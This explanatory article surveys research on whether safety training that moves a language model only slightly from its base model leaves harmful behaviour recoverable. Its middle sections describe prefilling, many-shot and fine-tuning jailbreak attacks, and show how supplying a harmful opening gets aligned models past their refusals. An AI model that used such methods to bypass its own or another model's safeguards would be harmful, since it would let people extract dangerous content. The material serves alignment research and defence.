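# Staying Close to the Base Model: Whether Small Drift Leaves Harmful Pretrained Behaviour Within Reach

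## Base models, safety training and how drift between them is measured

A large language model is first trained to predict text. Developers then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse requests that would help someone do harm. This second stage usually leaves the model statistically close to the original, partly because developers often penalise it for moving away. Some researchers think this closeness leaves safety shallow, confined to the first few words of an answer, with the harmful behaviour learned from internet text still in the model. Others value it because it helps the model keep its earlier abilities.

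### From predicting text to answering requests

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which reports an early experiment at OpenAI, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it.

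Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters to make the token that comes next more probable, across a very large body of text. A model trained only this way is a base model. It continues the text it is given, so it may not answer a question. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that receives a question about the capital of France and continues with the same question about Germany and then Italy.

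The pretraining objective does not distinguish harmful text from harmless text. It rewards a model for predicting what a human author would plausibly have written next, and human authors have written a great deal that no developer wants an assistant to repeat. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of people believe. A model should know about the misconception, but it should not assert it half the time, as prediction alone would teach it to do. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tested two small base models on 330 harmful instructions, with GPT-4 judging the output. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and Gemma-7B to 85.4%. For the versions that their developers had trained as assistants, the figures were 0% and 2.1%.

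Post-training covers everything that happens between those two conditions. It typically begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but now trains on examples of requests followed by good answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, whose recipe later work copied. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and its supervised dataset contained about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations of the desired behaviour. After this step, a model answers like an assistant, imitating the demonstrations.

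Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model using scores for its own answers. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The language model then wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and an optimisation algorithm made high-scoring answers more probable. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, which only trains the model to imitate examples, this step also lowers the probability of answers that the model already tends to write and that people dislike.

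InstructGPT's contractors put helpfulness first when they labelled training data, even where a request might be harmful. The same training procedure becomes safety training when the demonstrations show refusals and the preferences favour them. By 2026 developers had added further stages, including reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks where software can check the answer. Lambert says leading models go through many rounds of training.

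### The penalty on drift

The usual measure of how far training has moved a model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. It is calculated by taking the logarithm of the ratio between each outcome's probability under the first distribution and its probability under the second, then averaging those logarithms using the first distribution's probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

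Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can do only two things with a certain harmful request. Before safety training it refuses with probability 0.30 and complies with probability 0.70. Afterwards the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01. The divergence of the trained model from the original is

$$0.99\,\ln\frac{0.99}{0.30} + 0.01\,\ln\frac{0.01}{0.70} \approx 1.14 \text{ nats.}$$

Measuring from the original model to the trained one instead gives about 2.62 nats. If training cut compliance a further hundredfold, to 0.0001, this figure would more than double, to 5.84 nats, while the figure measured from the trained model to the original would rise only to 1.20. Post-training normally uses the trained-to-original direction, which heavily penalises raising the probability of answers that were unlikely under the original model, but only lightly penalises abandoning answers that were likely.

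The standard objective for reinforcement learning from human feedback subtracts this quantity from the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here *x* is a prompt, *y* is an answer that the model π writes to it, and *r* is the reward. The expectation is an average over prompts and answers, and the divergence is also averaged over prompts. The reference model, π_ref, stays fixed during training. The coefficient β sets the penalty on drift, so a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference to increase reward.

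The reference model is often a fine-tuned model rather than the base model. Ziegler and colleagues measured drift from a pretrained model in their summarisation experiments, but OpenAI measured InstructGPT's drift from a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning. Lambert reports that this is still the most common choice. The penalty then does not cover any drift that occurred during supervised fine-tuning, so a small divergence during reinforcement learning is weak evidence that the finished model is close to its base model.

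The penalty's original purposes had little to do with harmful content. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, credits the idea to Jaques and colleagues, who in 2019 used a copy of the initial model to restrain training. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep passages coherent and on topic, because their human judges rated only style, for instance how positive a passage sounded. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for keeping the penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it holds the model's output near the text on which the reward model was trained. A reward model only approximates human preference, and far from its training data it may give high scores to nonsense, which the optimiser will then train the model to produce.

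Later experience with the penalty is mixed. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training models to reason at length, drops the penalty on the grounds that such models have to move far from their starting point anyway. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training collapsed without the penalty, and a β of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. In *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a model trained on answers from an out-of-date copy of itself collapsed even with β at 0.001, and the penalty lowered the best accuracy it reached. Most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback still include the penalty, according to Lambert. For reasoning tasks with checkable answers, it is one option among several.

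Direct preference optimisation, the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective by another route. They start from a known result: the best possible solution to the penalised objective is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, the equation expresses the reward of an answer through the ratio between its probability under the trained model and under the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues substitute that expression into a standard model of human preference, in which only the difference between two rewards matters, so that *Z* cancels. What remains is an ordinary classification loss on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A developer can minimise it directly,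 with no separate reward model and no sampling of answers during training.

The reweighting formula also shows that the penalised objective can make an unwanted answer rarer but cannot eliminate it, because a finite reward only multiplies the probability the reference model gave that answer. Take the invented model that refuses with probability 0.30, and suppose refusal earns two more points of reward than compliance. The ideal trained model still complies about 4% of the time at β = 0.5, and about once in 200 million attempts at β = 0.1.

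### Adding up drift over a whole answer

Real answers run to hundreds of tokens, and the divergence between two models over whole answers has a useful structure. Because an answer's probability is a product over tokens, the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities is a sum, with one term for each position. The next step is to average each term over the answers that the trained model writes. Tokens after a given position do not affect that position's term, and their probabilities sum to one, so they drop out. The remaining average runs over the openings that lead up to the position and over the next token, and for a fixed opening it is exactly the KL divergence between the two next-token distributions. Writing *y* with the subscript *<t* for the tokens before position *t*, the result is

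$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_{t} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

*Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) sets out the algebra line by line for texts of fixed length. For scale, in one set of experiments Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 8 nats for 24-token continuations, an average of a third of a nat per token.

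The averaging matters for safety because each position counts only in proportion to how often the trained model produces the opening that leads to it. Suppose the first token settles whether the invented model refuses or complies, and contributes 1.14 nats to the total. Suppose also that safety training has changed the rest of a compliant answer by a substantial 3 nats. The trained model begins that way only once in a hundred times, so this change adds 0.03 nats, for a total of 1.17. If training had left the rest of the compliant answer untouched, the total would be 1.14. The totals are nearly equal, even though the two cases differ greatly for anyone who can force a compliant opening.

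For this reason, Qi and colleagues computed the divergence between the aligned and base models at each position in a fixed set of harmful answers, including positions the aligned model was unlikely to reach. Their per-token figures use the same formula as the training penalty but average it over different text.

In practice, researchers can only estimate even the ordinary total divergence, because an exact calculation would have to cover every possible string (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*). They estimate it from sampled answers, but the simplest estimator is so noisy that it sometimes gives a negative value, which is impossible for the true divergence. Amini and colleagues reduce the noise by sampling only the text that precedes each position and computing the divergence at that position exactly.

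### Three attacks and how researchers score them

In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first tokens of the model's answer and lets the model continue from them. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download. Qi and colleagues noted in 2024 that Anthropic also offered its customers an interface for prefilling Claude's answers.

A many-shot attack fills the prompt with invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then ends with the real request. The attacker only needs to be able to send a long prompt, so a customer of a hosted model can attempt it as easily as someone who has the weights.

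In a fine-tuning attack, an attacker trains an aligned model further until it stops refusing harmful requests. The attacker needs either the model's weights or an account with a company that lets customers fine-tune its models on their own data.

Researchers usually report the result of an attack as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge decides the model answered harmfully. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases, a trained classifier or another language model, and the choice of judge can decide the result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open-weight models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translated the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% when the judge counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, and 2.7% when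 the judge was a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answer was. The researchers read the 50 final answers from one of the three models, Vicuna-7B, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent tries. When Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2 each of their 50 requests 100 times without any attack, the language-model judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

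Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if they estimate the same kind of quantity, over a comparable range of requests and attempts, and if each judge tracks the harm it is supposed to detect. They liken comparing rates without meeting these conditions to a clinical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Published rates often don't meet the conditions. *MT-JailBench* (2026) re-scored several attacks, counting a success only when three judges agreed, and the rates fell most for attacks whose original judges had been permissive. A rate of 60% in one study and 40% in another is therefore weak evidence about which model is safer. Differences within a single study are better evidence when the judge, the requests and the number of attempts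 stay the same.

Attack success rates measure what an outsider can extract from a model, and KL divergence measures how far training has moved it from the base model. The dispute is over how much of the base model's behaviour an outsider can still extract when training has moved the model only a little.

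## The view that small drift leaves safety shallow

The case against small drift builds on an earlier idea that post-training mostly changes a model's style. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this the superficial alignment hypothesis in *LIMA*. They proposed that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small number of examples should be enough for post-training. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on 1,000 requests and answers, without reinforcement learning. On 300 test prompts, human annotators rated its answers equal to GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases.

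Only 13 of the 1,000 examples showed the model refusing a harmful or offensive request. Even so, the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, including six of the ten with malicious intent. It did worse when the intent was implicit. Thirty prompts are a small sample, but the result suggests that a model needs very little training to start refusing, and that refusals learned from so few examples have gaps.

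### Steering a base model by prompt alone

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, examined how post-training changes a model's output token by token. They had an aligned model answer 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the aligned model's choice. With Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that shifted most were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Here", along with words of apology and refusal. The KL divergence between the two models also fell as the answer went on.

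These measurements use the aligned model's own answers. Where the aligned model refused, they show that the two models continue a refusal in similar ways once it has begun, but not what either model would do partway through a harmful answer.

Lin and colleagues then kept the base models' weights unchanged and added to the prompt a short description of a helpful and responsible assistant and three sample exchanges, about 1,000 tokens in all. ChatGPT scored the answers to 200 harmful requests for safety, from 1 to 5. Llama-2-7B scored 1.57 with a plain template, 4.29 with the three examples and 4.97 with eight. Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta had put through full safety training, scored 5.00. Mistral-7B scored 4.92 with three examples, compared with 4.75 for its fine-tuned version.

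This is the limiting case of small drift, since training has not changed the model at all. A few pages of text produced refusals almost as reliably as Meta's training did, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence that training has changed much inside a model. The scores do not show whether the prompted refusals would withstand an attack.

Researchers disagree about the broader hypothesis. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that *LIMA* and similar studies show that superficial methods work to some degree, but do not establish how much of alignment is superficial. Other critics, including Raghavendra and colleagues in 2024 and Lambert in 2025, pointed out that on many tasks a model needs a lot of post-training before its performance levels off. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil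 and colleagues (2026) attribute part of the disagreement to undefined terms such as "knowledge". They propose measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights.

By that measure, the hypothesis holds in an altered form. On the open-weight models SmolLM3 and Olmo 3, programs as small as 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some tasks. But getting the best performance from a pretrained model typically required programs of megabytes to gigabytes, and post-training shortened the necessary program by several orders of magnitude. So post-training may add little knowledge and still greatly change how easily someone can reach what the model already knows. The tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, so the result applies to safety only by analogy. By that analogy, safety training would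 make harmful knowledge harder to reach without removing it.

### What shallow safety alignment means

Qi and colleagues turned this general idea into a specific claim about safety. In the 2025 conference version of their paper, they call safety alignment shallow if it mainly changes the base model's distribution over the first few output tokens, which is enough to induce a basic refusal. Depth here means position in the answer, though they acknowledge that it could have other meanings, such as whether safety survives further training.

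In their extreme case, training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves the probability of the rest, given that token, at one. The whole answer then has probability zero, so a tester who only asks the harmful question will see a safe model, although training has changed nothing beyond the first token.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, state the idea formally with two conditions. Write *p*_data for the distribution of answers in the safety training data and *t* for the number of answer tokens so far. For small tolerances ε₁ and ε₂, and some pair of positions *t*₁ ≤ *t*₂, alignment is shallow if

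$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\mathrm{data}}\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{aligned}}\big) < \varepsilon_1 \ \text{ for } t < t_1, \qquad \big\|p_{\mathrm{aligned}} - p_{\mathrm{base}}\big\| < \varepsilon_2 \ \text{ for } t > t_2,$$

where each distribution is over the next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. Early in the answer the aligned model matches the refusals it was trained on. Later it is nearly the base model again, whatever the answer so far contains.

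### The refusal-prefix experiment

Aligned models of the time began their refusals with very few different phrases. On the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues used, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-1.1-7B-IT began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues started the two base models' answers with phrases like these and let the models continue. The table gives the share of instructions that led to a harmful answer.

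| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With any of these openings, the aligned versions gave no harmful answers. The judge scored each output from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful, so the low figures may leave out some partly harmful answers. But the same rule applied in every row, and the drop is far too large for scoring to explain.

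The 2024 preprint by Qi and colleagues reported the same figures but made the stronger claim that starting a response with "I cannot fulfill" was enough to make a base model as safe as an aligned one. The conference version rightly drops that claim, since the base models still answered 5.4% and 2.7% of the instructions harmfully.

People who write that they cannot help with something rarely go on to help with it, and a base model has already learned this pattern from ordinary text. Safety training can therefore get nearly the full effect by making a few opening tokens of a refusal more probable, without teaching the model how to continue it. A procedure that checks only whether the finished answer is a refusal will reward that small change as much as a thorough one. Qi and colleagues call this a shortcut. The base-model results show that the shortcut was available, but only a comparison with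 the aligned models can show whether developers' training had used it.

### Where the divergence falls

Qi and colleagues made that comparison by measuring their per-token divergence along harmful answers. They generated an answer to each of the 330 instructions with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards they had removed. For both the Llama and Gemma pairs, the average divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

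They conclude that safety training used most of its divergence "budget", a term from Gao and colleagues (2022), on the opening tokens. The total divergence is a sum over token positions, so it can be thought of as an amount that training distributes among them. If a refusal opening already settles how the answer will continue, training gains little by using any of that amount on later tokens.

The metaphor is imperfect because the training penalty barely counts positions that the trained model almost never reaches. Changing the model's behaviour deep inside a harmful answer would therefore have added almost nothing to the penalty. The curve shows where training changed the model, but not whether the penalty is the reason.

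### From closeness to recoverable harm

The argument starts from small drift and concludes that an outsider can recover harmful pretrained behaviour. Some of its steps rest on measurements and others on inference.

1. *Small total drift leaves the model close to its base model in the later part of a harmful answer.* This is an inference, and it can fail, because the total gives those tokens almost no weight.
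2. *Aligned models are in fact close to their base models there.* Qi and colleagues measured this, for two pairs of models with about seven billion parameters each and for harmful answers from a single source.
3. *A base model that has begun a harmful answer carries on with it.* The evidence is good. Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability that the Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B base models gave to each successive token. It rose sharply after the first few positions and stayed high, for harmful answers as well as for refusals.
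4. *The aligned model will carry on too.* The divergence curve only suggests this, but Qi and colleagues also tested it by prefilling, and the share of harmful outputs rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more of the harmful answer.
5. *An outsider can get the model past its opening refusal.* This depends on the outsider's access. Qi and colleagues argue that optimised prompts, repeated sampling and fine-tuning attacks all work in this way, which is an interpretation of attacks that were mostly known already. They say that it does not explain every vulnerability.

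The prefilling test is needed because two models can be close at each token and still behave differently over a long answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model has a 0.01% chance at each token of breaking off a harmful answer, and that training raises this to 1%. The divergence at each position is only about 0.04 nats, which would be barely visible on a plot with a tall peak at the start. Yet over 200 tokens the trained model would break off about 87% of the time, and the base model about 2% of the time. A model with a low curve may therefore still usually recover. Nor does a high curve prove that a model is safe, since, as Qi and colleagues point out, KL divergence does not indicate whether a model has moved in a safer direction.

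They conclude that developers should train models to return to refusal even when they are already deep into a harmful answer. Prateek Mittal, one of the paper's authors, says in Princeton University's *Why it’s so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that this deeper alignment is necessary for more robust defences but not sufficient on its own.

### How widely researchers accept the diagnosis

ICLR (2025), a major machine-learning conference, named the paper one of its three outstanding papers of the year. Later work often starts from its finding. *ShallowDefend* (2026), which proposes a defence for multi-turn conversations, calls the shallowness of current safety alignment "known". In *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that every refusal they collected from Llama-2-7B-Chat, for 50 harmful requests, began with the token "I".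 They built a defence that forces a model to output its usual first refusal token, and tested it on Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

Fewer studies have repeated the divergence measurement. *A2D* (2025) adapts it to diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of an answer in any order, and reports that their alignment is strong in the first steps of generation and weakens later. *SAVeR²* (2026) and *ShallowDefend* apply it to their own models, which were trained for deeper alignment. In both cases the divergence from the base model continues well past the opening tokens, so post-training need not produce a divergence that fades after the first few.

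Most of the evidence on recent models concerns how much the start of an answer determines the rest. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) compares the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4 31B on mathematics problems. The tuned model puts nearly all its probability on a single first token, while the base model spreads it more widely. Post-training evidently still affects the first token strongly, though this experiment did not involve harmful requests.

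Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested whether reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, recover from a bad start. They used Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. A simple classifier trained on each model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning predicted, with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, whether the model would eventually refuse. The wording of that token predicted very little, so the outcome did not depend on a stock phrase. Once the first fifth of the reasoning was fixed, the outcome rarely changed. These results support the claim that whether a model refuses is settled early. They give weaker support to the claim about closeness to the base model, because the classifier involves no comparison with one.

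In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment very similar to the refusal-prefix one on two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Both models usually began with an agreeable word such as "Okay", even when they went on to refuse. Forcing a single safety-related token at the start of the reasoning cut the share of harmful answers from 49.2% to 20.1% for the 7B model and from 37.4% to 4.5% for the 8B model. Forcing longer openings, of up to eight tokens, did not consistently lower these shares further.

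*Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) is the widest check on recent models. It reports prefilling tests on models including Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, gpt-oss and Claude Sonnet 4, and describes current alignment as "strong but shallow". Outsiders can run only behavioural tests of this kind on a closed model such as Claude, because the divergence measurement needs next-token probabilities from both the aligned model and its base model, and Anthropic has not released the base model.

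## The view that small drift keeps a model capable

Training a neural network on a new task moves its parameters away from their starting values. This often makes the network worse at tasks it had already learned, because the same parameters serve all of them. McCloskey and Cohen described this problem in 1989, and it became known as catastrophic forgetting. In a language model the loss is usually partial. After fine-tuning on chemistry questions, for instance, a model may still write code, but less well than before.

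*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) makes the strongest case for staying close to the base model. It argues that a model forgets more the further training moves it from the base model, and that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting because it moves the model only a little.

### Comparing two ways to learn the same task

Shenfeld and colleagues trained copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open-weight assistant, each on one new task: mathematics problems, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a model that controls robots, to pick up a can in simulation.

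Each task had a supervised version and a reinforcement learning version, with the same prompts. In the supervised version of the mathematics and chemistry tasks, the model imitated correct answers from a stronger model (DeepSeek R1 or GPT-4o). In the reinforcement learning version, it wrote its own answers and received a reward of one if correct and zero if wrong. For the language models, the reinforcement learning algorithm was GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more probable. Shenfeld and colleagues set the KL penalty to zero.

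Forgetting in the language models was measured by the fall in accuracy on six benchmarks unrelated to the new task. Two covered common sense, and the others covered general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. None tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. For the robot, the old skill was opening and closing drawers.

Because a training run that learns little can also forget little, Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with each method under different settings and compared the best trade-offs each reached between accuracy on the new task and scores on old ones. As accuracy on the new task rose, reinforcement learning left the old scores nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them. The gap was widest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp drop in the old scores. On the chemistry task,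 the trade-off persisted when supervised fine-tuning was applied to larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

### The forgetting law and the digit task

Shenfeld and colleagues then looked for a single quantity that would predict forgetting under either method. The best predictor was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where τ is the new task, π₀ the starting model and π the trained one. They call the relation an empirical forgetting law. It requires no data from the old tasks, which for a general-purpose model are too numerous to list. The divergence runs from the original model to the trained one, the reverse of the usual training penalty, so abandoned answers count heavily.

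Most of the evidence for the law comes from a toy problem that uses a network small enough to train hundreds of times. Shenfeld and colleagues first trained a three-layer network on two tasks, with 500 images for each. One task was to classify pictures of clothing. The other was to give a handwritten digit any label of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 were all correct for a 4. They then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much its performance on the clothing task fell.

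The digit task has many perfect solutions, some much nearer the original network than others. Suppose the original network, given an image of an even digit, assigns each even label a probability of 0.18 and each odd label 0.02. One of the supervised datasets labelled every even digit 0. A network that learns this perfectly is always right, and the KL divergence from it to the original is 1.71 nats on that image. A network that drops the odd labels and keeps all five even ones equally likely is also always right, but its divergence is only 0.11 nats.

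The results from reinforcement learning and from two different supervised labellings fell on one curve when forgetting was plotted against KL divergence. A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). KL divergence in the opposite direction did nearly as well, with an R² of 0.93, while measures of how far the network's weights had moved reached only 0.34 to 0.58. The fit was looser for the language models, with an R² of 0.71.

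Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether closeness to the original network, rather than some other feature of reinforcement learning, preserved performance on the clothing task. For each digit, they calculated the perfectly accurate label distribution closest to the original network's and drew supervised labels from it. Training on these "oracle" labels preserved more of the clothing task than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off between learning the digits and retaining the clothing task. On this toy task, then, forgetting depended more on the network's final distribution than on the algorithm that produced it.

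### Why a model's own answers keep it nearby

Reinforcement learning of this kind is on-policy, which means that the model learns from answers it has just written itself. The reason this favours nearby solutions is easiest to see with a right-or-wrong reward. Let *p* be the model's current distribution over answers, and *S* the set of correct ones. For any distribution *q* that contains only correct answers,

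$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid S)\big) + \ln\frac{1}{p(S)}.$$

The last term is the same for every *q*. The first term is zero only when *q* equals *p*(·|*S*), the model's current distribution with the wrong answers removed and the rest scaled up. Sampling from the model and keeping the correct answers produces exactly this distribution. Each update therefore pulls the model towards the nearest perfect solution, whereas supervised fine-tuning pulls it towards whatever distribution the supplied answers came from.

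The equation also shows that this advantage runs out when the model rarely succeeds to begin with. A model that already answers correctly a quarter of the time has to move at least 1.39 nats to answer correctly every time, while one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has to move at least 6.91 nats.

Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated updates converge to the perfect solution closest to the original model, among those the model can represent, provided that the set of possible models has a certain geometry. They acknowledge that neural networks generally lack this geometry. The proof also uses the divergence from the trained model to the original, while the forgetting law uses the divergence in the other direction.

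An experiment on the chemistry task supports the explanation more directly. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers and penalises wrong ones. Shenfeld and colleagues tested all four combinations of these two features. Models trained on their own answers drifted less and forgot less, whether or not the method penalised wrong answers.

### Where the law weakens

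In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) independently reached the same practical conclusion. They trained four Llama and Qwen assistants, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic game. When Llama 3.1 8B learned the arithmetic game, supervised fine-tuning raised its score by 25.5 points and lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4. GRPO raised the score by 60.4 points with no loss on the other tasks. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models on instruction following, so most of the protection came from training on the model's own answers.

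Chen and colleagues found weaker support for the forgetting law. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52. A straight-line fit with that correlation has an R² of 0.27, well below the 0.71 that Shenfeld and colleagues report for a curve. This was a hard test because it pooled tasks with divergences ranging from under one nat to more than a thousand. But some individual comparisons also go against the law. On the general-knowledge task, Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points after drifting 39 nats when it trained on its own initial answers, but only 28.9 points after drifting 48 nats when it trained on a larger model's answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the relation is "still not fully understood".

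The model trained on its own initial answers also poses a problem for the projection argument. It learned only from correct answers it had written before training began, which are a sample from the nearest perfect distribution, yet it still forgot heavily. This is probably because a handful of fixed answers per prompt represents that distribution poorly, so repeated training pushes the model towards those particular answers. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting.

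A simulation by Chen and colleagues also shows that reinforcement learning loses its advantage as the new task becomes less like anything the model already does. This agrees with the projection argument, in which a model that rarely succeeds at a task must move further from its starting point to learn it.

Later results mostly confirm that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but not that it prevents forgetting entirely. In *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), supervised training on a stronger model's outputs lowered accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 87.6% to 83.6%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 89.6%. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five recent visual reasoning tasks in turn. They measured accuracy on each task just after training on it and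 again after training on all five. The average fell from 59.3% to 48.5% with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, and from 62.8% to 40.3% with supervised fine-tuning. The loss with reinforcement learning was about half as large, but at 11 points it was still substantial.

Luo and colleagues attribute the loss to measuring drift in the wrong place. A KL penalty during training covers only prompts from the new task, whereas forgetting is a change in behaviour on old ones. They prove that if *K* is the divergence from the old model to the new one over whole answers to the old task's prompts, accuracy on that task can fall by at most

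$$\sqrt{K/2}.$$

The guarantee is too loose to use in practice, since it guarantees a loss of at most 10 points only if *K* is no more than 0.02 nats. But it does show that closeness matters on the old task's prompts, so drift on the new task indicates drift on the old one only if the two sets of prompts are similar. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) analyses a form of on-policy training with a teacher model. It assumes the forgetting law, so its results on forgetting hold only where the law does.

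For safety, the old task is refusing harmful requests. A model may stay very close to its starting point on mathematics problems and still respond differently when asked to help with a crime. *DataShield* (2026) measured drift on harmful prompts after fine-tuning aligned models on harmless examples. The examples that damaged safety least also left the model's distribution closest to the original aligned model's.

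### Close to which model?

Shenfeld and colleagues call their starting model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, the "base model", but it had already been post-trained. The four models Chen and colleagues used were also assistants. Low drift in these experiments therefore means staying close to a model that already had some tendency to refuse, not to an untuned base model.

This removes much of the apparent conflict with Qi and colleagues, who measured the distance between aligned models and their true base models. Low drift tends to preserve the refusals of an aligned starting model, including any weaknesses they have, and the willingness of a starting model with no safety training to help with harmful requests.

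### Whether low drift preserves refusals

The best-matched test with aligned starting models is *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained four assistants on mathematics and programming, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (GRPO with a KL penalty). They measured 15 aspects of behaviour before and after training, including refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks and making factual errors. The average absolute change was 4.96 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and 1.53 after reinforcement learning. With a five-point margin, 18 of the 60 combinations of model and measure had shifted after supervised fine-tuning, compared with three after reinforcement learning.

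Supervised fine-tuning improved behaviour about as often as it harmed it, so the figures measure stability rather than safety. Elcock and colleagues also added a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning on two of the models. Increasing its coefficient from zero to 0.5 reduced average drift from 4.68 points to 2.29, but the penalty pulled behaviour back towards the starting model whether the original change had been good or bad.

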